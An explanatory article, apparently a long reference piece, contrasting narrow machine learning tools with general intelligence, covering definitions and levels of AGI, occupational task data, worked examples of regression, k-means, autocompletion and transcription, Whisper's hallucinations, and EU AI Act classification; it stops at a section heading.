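# Narrow machine learning tools and general intelligence: how they differ, and whether connected tools can do a whole job

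## What "narrow" and "general" mean, and what a job consists of

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Most machine learning tools do one thing, such as predicting the price of a house, sorting customers into groups, suggesting the next word on a phone keyboard or turning a recording into text. Researchers call such tools narrow, and contrast them with general intelligence, which is the ability to do well at a wide range of tasks, including tasks for which nobody prepared the system. People have this ability to a considerable degree, and several companies are trying to build machines that have it. A firm with a dozen good narrow tools might hope to connect them and hand over a whole job to them without needing general intelligence.

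A component, the smallest part of a system of connected tools, is a program or trained model that turns one fixed kind of input into one fixed kind of output. A phone's transcription program, for example, turns sound into text. A narrow system is competent at one task or a small family of tasks, however good it is at them. The kitchen voice assistants of the 2010s were narrow systems. One component transcribed the request, another matched the words to a command, and a third produced the spoken answer. Together they could set a timer, play a song or report the weather, but a developer had to build any new kind of function before the owner could use it.

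General intelligence is harder to define, and a machine can meet one definition but not another. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, compared nine definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Shane Legg described a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Murray Shanahan required that the machine can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human. A machine that handled every ordinary office task but never learned a new one would meet Legg's definition but not Shanahan's. *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Pennachin and Goertzel, also emphasises learning, describing a general system as one that gets better at novel types of problem as it gains experience with them. Any definition that includes tasks the system was not prepared for belongs in the same group. Legg and Marcus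 Hutter, and later François Chollet, wrote formal definitions.

Generality is a matter of degree, and even human intelligence is partly specialised. Pennachin and Goertzel point out that most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem comes in a familiar social setting. The General Problem Solver, an early AI program, was less general than its name suggests. It broke a goal into subgoals until each was small enough for a simple rule. It could solve the Towers of Hanoi and puzzles in which letters stand for digits, but it did not learn, and Pennachin and Goertzel do not count these puzzles as general problems.

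### Where the terms come from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference draft about war by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud used the phrase for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can do any industrial or military work that would otherwise need human intelligence. His examples ranged from organising a mine to planning a battle.

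The phrase spread from a suggestion Legg made to Goertzel, when neither man knew of Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI". He thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for a better one, and Legg, who had worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so", while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, gives the year as 2001.

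Goertzel (2007) believed he got the term "narrow AI" from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who seems to be its source. Kurzweil contrasted narrow AI with "strong AI". Goertzel disliked that pairing because the natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", an odd word for IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, and because "strong AI" already had a meaning in philosophy.

That meaning comes from John Searle, who wrote in 1980 about whether a machine could have a mind. Strong AI, in his sense, is the thesis that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" and can literally understand things. Weak AI treats the computer only as a useful tool for studying minds. Neither thesis concerns the number of tasks a program can do. A chess program with a mind, if such a thing is possible, would still be narrow, while a program that did all the work of an office with no inner life would be general but not strong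 AI in Searle's sense. Gubrud made the same separation when he wrote that his systems need not be "conscious" so long as they could replace human brains in tasks. Morris and colleagues add a practical reason for keeping the mind out of the definition, because scientists have no agreed method for finding out whether a machine is conscious, but anyone can test what it does. People still use "weak AI" loosely for narrow AI, and "strong AI" for AGI.

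### Breadth, skill and autonomy

Morris and colleagues place AI systems on a grid that measures performance and generality separately, so a program can get better without becoming more general. Performance, or depth, is how well the system does a task compared with people. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. The examples below are theirs, and they call the placements approximate.

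| Performance | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks through a website |
| 1. Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini, in their 2023 versions |
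| 2. Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant | No example |
| 3. Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator Dall-E 2 | No example |
| 4. Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | No example |
| 5. Superhuman: better than all humans | The chess program Stockfish, the protein-structure program AlphaFold | No example (this would be artificial superintelligence) |

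Stockfish plays chess better than any person alive and does nothing else, so it sits at the bottom of the narrow column. The chatbots of 2023 were mediocre at most things but could attempt a great many of them, which puts them near the top of the general column. Making Stockfish stronger would not move it one column to the right. (The general column reflects the language models of 2023, programs trained to predict the next piece of a text, and nobody should take its empty cells as a verdict on the systems of 2026.)

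To count as Competent AGI, a system must reach at least the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, though it may do far better on some. The percentile is measured against adults who have the skill in question, so a test of English writing compares the system with people who are literate and fluent in English. Morris and colleagues estimated that the leading chatbots in September 2023 were already Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, so their overall rating was Emerging.

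Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks belong on the list or how many of them a system must pass. They expect the required share to be very high but don't commit to a figure, such as 90%. They also don't propose a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). The grid therefore provides shared terms, but two people who accept it can still disagree about where to place a new system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a study of how to judge claims about AGI, finds that the step from human percentiles to levels also needs further specification.

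Another objection is that the grid's two columns make breadth an either-or property. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, attributes this objection to Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel. Their paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), proposes levels of generality instead. According to the survey, there are five levels, based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters. The objection looks sound, since Siri and Stockfish share a column even though Siri does a few dozen things and Stockfish only plays chess.

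Burnell and colleagues propose replacing the single placement with tests of ten mental faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of a human sample that the system outperforms. Their sample is a cross-section of adults with at least an upper secondary education, whereas the grid compares systems with people who have the relevant skill. This difference matters greatly for questions about work, because a program that beats most adults at bookkeeping may be far worse than most bookkeepers.

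They also hold that testers should assess a system as a whole, including any tools built into it. They acknowledge that this has an awkward result, because the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the equipment around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. If testers assess the whole system, then a set of connected tools also counts as a system, and one can ask how broad it is regardless of how broad each tool is.

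A third scale, autonomy, measures how much a person still does while the system works. Morris and colleagues distinguish six levels. At level 0 a human does everything. At level 1 the AI is a tool, as when a writer runs a grammar checker. At level 2 it is a consultant that takes on a substantive role only when someone calls on it, for instance to summarise a set of documents. At level 3 the human and the AI collaborate as equals. At level 4 the AI leads and the human gives guidance or does sub-tasks, and at level 5 no human takes part. Economists and AI researchers often reduce this scale to augmentation, where a person works with the AI or checks its output, and automation, where no person does.

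A system's autonomy depends partly on its ability, since few people would leave an incompetent system alone, but somebody also chooses how much autonomy it gets. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary agent, meaning a system that chooses its own next actions and calls on tools to reach a goal. The developer can place this agent at any of five levels of autonomy by changing what the user has to do, while the model, the tools, the setting and the user's request stay the same. An autonomous system can also be narrow. Morris and colleagues class a fully self-driving car, which would need no driver, as a narrow system at level 4 or 5 of performance. They also allow that someone could build an AGI and decide not to let it run unattended.

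### Steps, tasks, jobs and occupations

A step is the smallest unit of work. A task is a piece of work given to one worker or one tool, and a job is the set of tasks that one person holds. A medical secretary's job might include typing up dictated letters, booking appointments, answering the telephone and chasing missing test results. Typing up a letter is one task with several steps: transcribing the recording, correcting the drug names, finding the patient's address, laying out the page and sending it to the doctor to sign. A transcription program does only the first of these steps and none of the secretary's other tasks.

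An occupation is a category of similar jobs. "Medical secretary" is an occupation, and the set of duties that one secretary has at one clinic is a job. Researchers studying how AI could affect work seldom have data on individual jobs, so they usually start from lists of what people in an occupation do. In the United States, the main list is the Occupational Information Network, or O*NET, which the Department of Labor produces.

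In release 31.0, O*NET's *Task Statements* file contains 18,838 short task descriptions, each tied to exactly one occupation. There are more than 900 occupations, according to the Learn & Work Ecosystem Library's entry on the occupation codes, so each has roughly twenty tasks on average. The file classifies most tasks as core or supplemental. A task is core if at least 67% of surveyed workers call it relevant to their job and its average importance rating is at least 3.0. Tasks that miss either threshold are supplemental. Some supplemental tasks are therefore irrelevant to the work of a third or more of the people in the occupation, and an individual job can differ a good deal from the list under its title.

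The information comes mostly from surveys of workers. For the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, which the database replaced, analysts watched and interviewed people at work and wrote up their tasks occupation by occupation. The National Research Council's *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010) reports critics' complaints that this left no common language for comparing jobs. "The O*NET content model", a review of the newer database, praises its large and representative samples but finds gaps and duplication in its coverage, and many survey items that are vague or too complicated.

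The format of the task file is a larger limitation for anyone studying connected tools. Each row has a description, a type, a date, a source and the number of workers who answered. It has no field for the steps inside a task, the order in which tasks happen, or what one task supplies to the next. A researcher can mark the tasks that some AI system can do, but the marks alone will not show whether the whole job would still get done if machines did those tasks. That depends on how tasks combine into jobs, and economists have competing models of that.

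### Two separate questions

Whether a system is general and whether machines can do a given job without a person are separate questions, but some well-known definitions of AGI combine them. Gubrud's definition includes the replacement of human brains at work. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in terms of breadth, skill, autonomy and employment: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

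A general system may still not do a whole job. It may be no better than an unskilled human at each of its many tasks, and an unskilled human can't do a company's accounts. It may also be unable to do physical work. Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of their requirements for AGI, so a machine could meet them all and be unable to change a dressing. Or the system may be able to do the job, but the law or a cautious employer keeps a person in it. Morris and colleagues would call a system an AGI once it had shown that it could do the required tasks, even if nobody ever used it for them.

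Machines could do a whole job with no person involved even if none of them is general. This can happen if the job consists of a few predictable tasks, a good narrow system exists for each, and each system's output is a usable input for the next. No part of the process then has to handle anything its builders did not foresee. For example, a self-driving car that can do nothing else could replace a driver whose only duty is to drive. To find out how many real jobs are like this, we have to study jobs rather than refine the definition of intelligence.

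The two answers are related. A system that matched the 90th percentile of skilled adults on nearly all non-physical tasks could presumably do most desk jobs, and repeated failure at ordinary desk work would be evidence against a claim that it had reached that level. But a test of one is a poor substitute for a test of the other. Burnell and colleagues designed their ten-faculty scheme to measure progress toward AGI, and they warn that it cannot replace trials of a system on the work its users want it to do. They expect scores on separate faculties to help explain why a system fails, and they rely on the trials to predict economic effects.

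## How linear regression, k-means clustering, autocompletion and transcription work

Linear regression predicts a number, k-means clustering sorts items into groups, autocompletion suggests the next words of a text, and transcription turns recorded speech into writing. Each of these components has an objective, a quantity that training makes as small or as large as possible. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. A simple regression line has two parameters, while a modern transcription model can have more than a billion.

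### Linear regression

Suppose a removal firm wants to estimate how long a move will take. It has records of three earlier jobs: a one-room flat took 2 hours, a two-room flat took 3 and a three-room flat took 5. The input is the number of rooms, x, and the output is a predicted number of hours, y. Linear regression assumes a straight-line relation between them:

y = a + bx

Here b, the slope, is the extra time for each room, and a, the intercept, is the height of the line at x = 0. No straight line passes through all three points, so the firm needs a rule for choosing among lines that miss. The usual rule is least squares, which the French mathematician Adrien-Marie Legendre published in 1805. For each job, take the difference between the real time and the time on the line, square it, and add up the squares:

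S = Σ (yᵢ − a − bxᵢ)²

S is the objective, and the best line has the smallest S. Squaring keeps errors above the line from cancelling errors below it. It also makes a large error count for more than several small ones, because one error of 4 hours adds 16 to the sum while four errors of 1 hour add only 4.

Calculus gives the answer directly. At the minimum, a tiny change in a or b leaves S where it is, so both derivatives are zero, and solving those two equations gives

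b = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

a = ȳ − bx̄

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The average move here has 2 rooms and takes 3.33 hours. The top of the fraction is (−1)(−1.33) + (0)(−0.33) + (1)(1.67) = 3, and the bottom is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. The slope is therefore 1.5 hours per room, and the intercept is 3.33 − 1.5 × 2 = 0.33. For a four-room flat the line gives 0.33 + 1.5 × 4 = 6.33 hours, or 6 hours and 20 minutes.

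This line misses the three known jobs by 10, 20 and 10 minutes, so its S is about 0.17. The line y = 1 + x goes exactly through the first two points but misses the third by an hour, so its S is 1. If the firm also records the floor and whether the building has a lift, the same method works with one slope for each input.

The formula determines only a and b. Someone at the firm chose to predict hours rather than breakages, picked the number of rooms as the input, and assumed a straight line. Someone also has to judge whether a new case is close enough to the old ones. The same line gives 60.33 hours for a forty-room hotel, though there is no good reason to expect hotels to follow the same pattern as flats. A typing error causes worse trouble. If a clerk enters 50 hours instead of 5 for the third job, the slope becomes 24 and the prediction for a four-room flat becomes 66.33 hours. The calculation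 runs as before, so a person, or another program that someone wrote to catch such errors, has to flag the absurd result.

Least squares also penalizes an estimate that is an hour too long as much as one that is an hour too short. For the firm, the short estimate may be worse, because a crew that runs late can lose the next customer, while a crew that finishes early costs an hour's wages. A manager might therefore sensibly quote seven hours when the model predicts 6.33.

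### K-means clustering

Unlike regression, k-means clustering doesn't need examples with known answers, such as the hours that past moves took. It takes a set of items, each described by one or more numbers, and divides them into k groups, where k is a number given as input. Like regression, it tries to minimise a sum of squares, in this case the squared distances from each item to the centre of its group.

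K-means clustering starts with k centres that someone picks. It assigns every item to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the average of the items assigned to it. It repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

For example, k-means clustering could group four gym members who visit 1, 2, 9 and 10 times a month, with k = 2 and poorly chosen starting centres at 1 and 2.

| Step | Centres | Groups | Sum of squares |
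|---|---|---|---|
| Assign | 1 and 2 | {1} and {2, 9, 10} | 113 |
| Move the centres | 1 and 7 | {1} and {2, 9, 10} | 38 |
| Assign | 1 and 7 | {1, 2} and {9, 10} | 14 |
| Move the centres | 1.5 and 9.5 | {1, 2} and {9, 10} | 1 |
| Assign | 1.5 and 9.5 | No change, so stop | 1 |

In the first round, 9 and 10 join the centre at 2 because it is nearer than the centre at 1. That centre then moves to 7, the average of 2, 9 and 10, so the member with 2 visits is now closer to the other centre. Neither step can increase the sum of squares, because assigning an item to its nearest centre cannot lengthen its distance, and the average of a group is the point with the smallest total squared distance to its members. A finite set of items can be divided into groups in only a finite number of ways, so the process must stop.

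K-means can stop at a poor answer. For example, four points might lie at the corners of a rectangle 4 units wide and 1 unit high. If the starting centres are at the middle of the top and bottom edges, the algorithm groups the two top corners together and the two bottom corners together. Each centre is already at the average of its group, so the algorithm stops, with a sum of squared distances of 16. Grouping the two left corners together and the two right corners together would give a sum of 1. The usual remedy is to run the algorithm from many different starting centres and keep the result with the smallest sum.

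Minimising the sum of squares is not a useful way to choose k, because adding groups nearly always lowers the sum, until there are as many groups as people. For the gym, the lowest possible sum is 65 with one group, 1 with two, 0.5 with three, and 0 with four, when each member is a group of one. Analysts often look for the point after which extra groups help very little, which here is clearly k = 2. Real data seldom has such a clear point, and the right number may depend on how many different letters the gym is willing to write to its members.

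Units also affect the groups. If the gym adds each member's yearly income in euros, a difference of 100 euros adds 10,000 to a squared distance, while a difference of 9 visits adds 81. The groups will reflect almost only income unless somebody rescales the numbers first.

The program also labels the groups only 1 and 2, and a person looks at the members and names one group occasional and the other regular. A new member with 5 visits goes into the first group because 5 is closer to 1.5 than to 9.5, although this member isn't much like anyone in either group. Whether to send that member the letter for occasional visitors is a business decision, and the sum of squares has no bearing on it.

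### Autocompletion

Autocompletion takes the text so far as its input and returns one or more likely continuations. The simplest version works by counting. Suppose the only text available for training is these four messages:

- see you on monday
- see you on monday
- see you on friday
- call me on friday

The program predicts the word after "on" by counting the words that followed it in the text. It was followed twice by "monday" and twice by "friday", so each gets a probability of 1/2. Looking back two words breaks the tie. After "you on", "monday" came up twice and "friday" once, so their probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. After "me on", only "friday" came up, so its probability is 1.

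Training chooses these fractions because they maximize the objective, which is the probability that the model gives to the training text. If p is the probability of "monday" after "you on", the three messages containing "you on" have a probability of p × p × (1 − p). This product is largest at p = 2/3, where it is about 0.148, compared with 0.125 at p = 1/2.

Counting gives "call me on monday" a probability of zero only because nobody in this small group wrote it. One old fix is to add 1 to every count. The messages contain seven different words, so after "me on" the word "friday" would get 2/8 and each of the other six would get 1/8. This makes "call me on monday" possible, along with nonsense like "call me on call". A larger collection of text fills some of the gaps, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million pairs and a trillion sequences of three, most of which never occur in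 any collection.

Neural networks, which are models built from many layers of simple calculations, deal with this better. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, and training tends to give similar lists to words that people use in similar ways. What it learns about "monday" then also affects its predictions for "tuesday". The objective is the same as before, a high probability for the word that really came next. (Developers begin the training of large language models with this objective too, on vastly more text.)

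A phone keyboard combines the preceding words with where the finger landed. Suppose someone has typed "see you" and then taps near the border between the i and o keys, followed by a clear n. Suppose also that 6% of taps aimed at i land on that spot, compared with 4% of taps aimed at o. On its own, the tap is better evidence for "in". But if "on" follows "see you" 30% of the time and "in" only 10%, multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.04 × 0.30 = 0.012 for "on" and 0.06 × 0.10 = 0.006 for "in". The keyboard therefore displays "on", which is twice as probable, even though the finger landed closer to the i.

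E-mail programs suggest whole phrases. Google introduced one such feature, Gmail's Smart Compose, in 2018. A program can build a phrase by predicting one word, adding it to the text and predicting again. In the four messages, "you" follows "see" with probability 1, "on" comes next with probability 1 and "monday" comes after that with probability 2/3, so the phrase "you on monday" has probability 2/3. The developer sets the minimum probability for showing a suggestion. The writer would see this one if the minimum were 0.6, but not if it were 0.7.

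The developer also chooses the training text and decides which words the program must never suggest. The writer makes the most important decision, which is whether to accept a suggestion or keep typing. The program suggests "See you on Monday" because people have often written it. If the meeting is on Friday, the suggestion is fluent but wrong, and a program that predicts only from text has no other information to check it against.

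### Transcription

Transcription takes a sound recording as input and returns text. For several decades, engineers built transcription systems as a sequence of three parts. The recording went in as short overlapping slices, typically a hundred of them for each second. An acoustic model estimated how well each slice matched each of the basic sounds of the language. A pronunciation dictionary listed the sounds that make up every word. A language model, often one that worked by counting as in the four messages above, estimated how likely each sequence of words was. A search program then looked for the words W with the largest value of

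P(sound | W) × P(W)

where the first term is the probability of the recorded sound if someone had said those words, and the second is the probability of anybody saying them.

The sentence "The patient has no fever" shows why both terms are necessary. "No" and "know" sound the same, so the acoustic model and the dictionary give them the same score. If the language model gives "no" a probability of 1 in 100 after "has" and "know" a probability of 1 in 10,000, the combined score for "no" is 100 times higher. A word missing from the dictionary, such as the name of a new drug, could not appear in the output, however clearly the doctor pronounced it.

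During the 2010s, researchers increasingly replaced the three parts with one network trained to turn sound into text. The best-known example is OpenAI's Whisper. *Introducing Whisper* (2022) describes a network with two halves that processes the recording in 30-second segments. The first half, the encoder, converts the sound into lists of numbers. The second half, the decoder, writes the text one piece at a time, predicting each piece from those numbers and the text already written. Its objective is therefore very close to that of autocompletion, except that the prediction also depends on the sound.

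OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours (nearly 78 years) of recordings from the internet with matching text. Of those, 117,000 hours were in 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 paired foreign speech with an English translation, according to *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the paper that introduced the model. Nobody checked that every transcript was right, but *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a survey of the field, explains that the amount and variety of the recordings made up for the errors and helped the model handle accents and background noise. OpenAI claimed at the time that Whisper approached human accuracy on English.

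Newer systems outperform Whisper, but many people still use it. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, counted about 4.6 million monthly downloads of Whisper large-v3 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compared with 568,000 for the nearest open rival. Zolkepli attributes Whisper's popularity partly to its permissive licence and its coverage of 99 languages. A more accurate rival covers 25, nearly all of them European.

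### Word error rate

Researchers usually measure a transcription system by its word error rate. They line up the program's text with a correct transcript and count the words it replaced (S), left out (D, for deletions) and added (I, for insertions). They then divide by N, the number of words in the correct transcript:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

A transcription program's word error rate doesn't measure how much a mistake changes the meaning. Suppose a speaker says "the patient has no fever", which is five words. If the program outputs "the patient had no fever", it has replaced one word, so its error rate is 1/5, or 20%. A doctor would probably ignore the change in tense. If the program outputs "the patient has a fever", the error rate is also 20%, but the transcript now reports a symptom the patient doesn't have.

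By this measure the best systems are now good. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems on twelve collections of recordings, with results as of 27 March 2026. On English clips of up to about 30 seconds, Cohere Labs Transcribe had the lowest average error rate, 5.42%, or roughly one wrong word in eighteen. Whisper large-v3 scored 7.44%. Long recordings were harder, and the best system on those, ElevenLabs Scribe v2, averaged 7.32%, against 11.2% for Whisper. Some models are also extremely fast. On the testers' hardware, one from NVIDIA ran at 3,390 times the speed of the recording, or about an hour of speech per second.

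These averages depend on choices unrelated to how well a program recognizes words. Before scoring, Srivastav and colleagues remove punctuation, capital letters and fillers such as "um", and they convert number words to digits so that a program isn't penalized for writing "0" where the transcript has "zero". Such adjustments can matter a great deal in languages other than English. In *OpenWER*, Kuhn and Zimmermann (2026) adjusted the text by rules specific to each of 52 languages and allowed for compound words that one transcript joins and another splits. For some languages, this lowered the measured error rate by up to 25 percentage points compared with common scoring software, with no change to the transcription system.

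The recordings matter at least as much. Zolkepli measured Whisper large-v3's error rate at 3.5% on clean audiobook readings, but 31.8% on real Malaysian speech, in which people often mix several languages in one sentence. A firm that plans around the 5.42% figure could easily underestimate its error rate by a factor of five or more.

*WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether word error rate tracks harm. The researchers took 298 patient utterances, about half from mock consultations with a general practitioner and the rest from real telephone calls after cataract operations. Two clinicians compared the correct words with the output of a commercial transcription system. They marked whether the difference would have changed their understanding of the patient, and if so whether the clinical impact was minimal or significant. Word error rate was a weak guide to their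 answers, so a low rate is poor evidence of safety. Measures that compare meaning did somewhat better, but none was reliable. The clinicians agreed on 79% of cases before discussing them, and mostly differed over whether an error had no impact or a minimal one. The sample contains only utterances with errors, and the researchers deliberately added some with many errors, so it can't be used to estimate how often a patient's words are transcribed dangerously wrong.

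Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, found the same problem by adding noise. They transcribed 272 recorded consultations with actors playing patients, using Whisper large-v3, and had a language model turn each transcript into a structured medical note. With mild background noise, the word error rate rose only from 16.54% to 17.25%, but the share of notes with a high-risk error doubled from 13.6% to 27.2%. In examples of such errors, "flights of stairs" became "steps", and pain that had lasted two hours was recorded as lasting two days. The exact percentages deserve some caution because another language model graded the notes, although it graded them against facts that physicians had checked. It is plausible that noise causes such errors, since it can hide a short word like "no" or "hours" as easily as an "um".

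A person who relies on a transcript therefore has to decide which words to check. If "the patient has no fever" is transcribed as "the patient has know fever", they will notice the error when they read it through. If it is transcribed as "the patient has a fever", the sentence is still grammatical, so they will miss the error unless they know the patient or go back to the recording.

### Invented text

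Word error rate is undefined for audio without speech, because the correct transcript is empty and the formula divides by N, which is then zero. Researchers instead count how often a system outputs any text for such audio, and Whisper does so very often. They call the invented text hallucination.

Zolkepli played Whisper large-v3 42 clips of the faint background sound of an empty room, and it wrote words for 61.9% of them. It also wrote words for 97% of 600 music clips. A typical invented phrase is "thank you for watching". This happens because the decoder is trained, like an autocompletion program, to continue a text with whatever is probable. Speech narrows the possibilities, but without it the decoder still produces likely text in complete, fluent sentences.

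Published hallucination rates for Whisper large-v3 differ widely. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a rate of 40.3% on sound without speech, from Barański and colleagues (2025). *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.88% before mitigation. The gap is partly due to different recordings and different rules for what counts as a hallucination. Zolkepli found that the rate on the empty-room clips rises from 61.9% to 100% if a lone full stop counts as output.

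These tests all used audio without speech, and the rates on ordinary recordings are far lower. Koenecke and colleagues (2024), whose results Zolkepli reports, ran Whisper on more than 13,000 clips of interviews that included people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful in some way, for instance because they described violence or made false associations. Speakers who paused for longer got more of them, so the people with the most severe difficulties were also the most likely to have invented text in their transcripts. At a rate of 1%, a clinic that transcribes hundreds of conversations a week could get several transcripts with invented text each week.

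Zolkepli also searched larger collections for clips in which a model either wrote words where a speech detector found no speech or repeated itself six or more times. The rate was 0.05% for speeches in the European Parliament, 2.94% for recordings of meetings, and 54.7% for miscellaneous YouTube audio. A developer who tests only on clean recordings will wrongly conclude that these errors are rare.

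Simple precautions help. An engineer can put a speech detector in front of the model so that silent stretches never reach it, or delete known phrases afterwards. Changing the model itself is harder, because a model that learns to stay quiet may also stay quiet when somebody is talking. Zolkepli compared the original with a version that Mesolitica, a Malaysian group, had trained further, partly on sounds without speech:

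| Share of clips | Whisper large-v3 | Mesolitica's version |
|---|---|---|
| Words written over an empty room | 61.9% | 16.7% |
| Words written over music | 97.0% | 31.0% |
| Words written over other sounds without speech | 89.9% | 9.3% |
| Spoken phrases correctly recovered | 69.8% | 41.1% |

Mesolitica's version invents much less text but misses much more speech, and it wrote nothing for 58% of the clips in which a speaker really did repeat a word or phrase. Zolkepli also trained Whisper on both sound with no speech and synthetic voices saying the phrases that the model tends to invent. The best resulting model wrote words on 2.4% of the empty-room clips (one of 42) and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases. On real recordings without a voice, however, it still wrote words 47.8% of the time, down from 99.9%. Aparin and colleagues left the trained parameters alone and altered the network's internal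 signals while it ran, which cut the rate of invented text they measured from 86.88% to 27.33% with a small loss of accuracy on speech. Both remedies greatly reduce the fault, but somebody still has to decide which transcripts a person will check.

### How EU guidance classes the four tools

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has to distinguish AI from other software, and general-purpose models from other models. The Commission, the EU's executive body, has published guidelines on both distinctions.

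The Act defines an AI system, in essence, as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), dated 29 July, list clustering among the AI techniques that learn from data without labels, with the example of a drug company that groups chemical compounds by similarity. The guidelines also list language models that learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) and speech recognition systems.

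The guidelines describe speech recognition systems that learn by predicting the next stretch of sound. OpenAI instead trained Whisper on recordings paired with text. This is supervised learning, which the Commission also counts as an AI technique.

Paragraph 42, however, excludes from the definition systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up and approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". (Logistic regression, a relative of linear regression, estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome.) The Commission accepts that such systems can infer, but holds that they do not go beyond basic data processing. It considers many years of established use one sign of this. A later paragraph also excludes programs that do no better than a basic statistical rule, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

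The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, objected when the Commission published the guidelines in February 2025, and the passages it quoted are still in the July text. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that paragraph 42 excludes regression from the definition of an AI system only where it serves optimisation. On this reading, an authority that used logistic regression to decide who qualifies for public assistance would be using an AI system. ICCL also says the guidelines contradict the Act's introduction, which says a system goes beyond basic data processing if it enables any one of learning, reasoning or modelling. Regression meets this test because it produces a model.

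ICCL's last complaint is that the Commission considers how long a method has been in use. It calls this reasoning "bizarre" because age should make no difference. This seems right, since k-means goes back to the 1950s and the Commission still lists clustering as an AI technique. The Commission does offer age only as an indication, and it insists on judging each system by its own features. But that leaves it unclear whether the removal firm's line is an AI system. ICCL's reading would probably count it as one, since it predicts and does not optimise anything for another program, but a strict reading of the paragraph on basic statistical rules might exclude it. The same doubt applies to the program that counts words in four messages, even though it predicts the next word. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle such questions.

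Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. *EU AI Act News* (July 2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives the same threshold. The removal firm's line and the gym's groups take a few dozen operations to compute and generate no language, so they don't come close to qualifying. A small model for a phone keyboard does generate text, but its training takes far less computation than the threshold.

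A transcription model writes text and may need a great deal of training, but it can still be a narrow tool. The European Commission gives the example of a model trained specifically to transcribe speech using 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold for general-purpose models. If transcription is the only task it can do competently, the Commission concludes that it "is not actually a general-purpose AI model". The Commission's example of a model that probably does qualify used the same number of operations, but was trained on a broad range of text from the internet and other sources. A model below the threshold also counts as general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks well, because the range of tasks is the deciding factor and computation is only a convenient first estimate of it.

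## The view that general intelligence differs in kind from narrow skill

Some researchers think that skill at a task differs in kind from the ability to learn new tasks, so no amount of skill makes a narrow system generally intelligent. For example, a developer can use 10²⁴ operations to train a transcription model that still only transcribes. These researchers don't claim that general machines are impossible, but they think better chess programs and better transcription are no sign that one is near.

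### How skill can be bought

François Chollet, then at Google, made the most detailed case for this view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which starts from chess. In the 1970s many researchers believed that a machine would need the whole range of human reasoning to play chess well. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through moves. Researchers had learned how to build a chess machine but very little about thinking. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have a general ability to learn, and we can expect them to learn other things. We can't expect this of a program that gained its skill in another way.

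According to Chollet, developers can make a program more skilled by writing their own knowledge into it or by giving it more training data. An extreme case is a table that stores a good move for each of a vast number of game situations and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough entries it could master any video game, but it would be useless for anything else. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top professionals. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

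Chollet thinks generality comes in degrees. A transcription model that copes with an unfamiliar voice generalises a little. A robot that could make coffee in any stranger's kitchen would generalise much more. People generalise more still, since they can take up tasks that have almost nothing in common with what they did before. The difference in kind is between skill and the ability to acquire it, so a developer can raise a program's skill as high as they like without making it any more general.

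### Two formulas for intelligence

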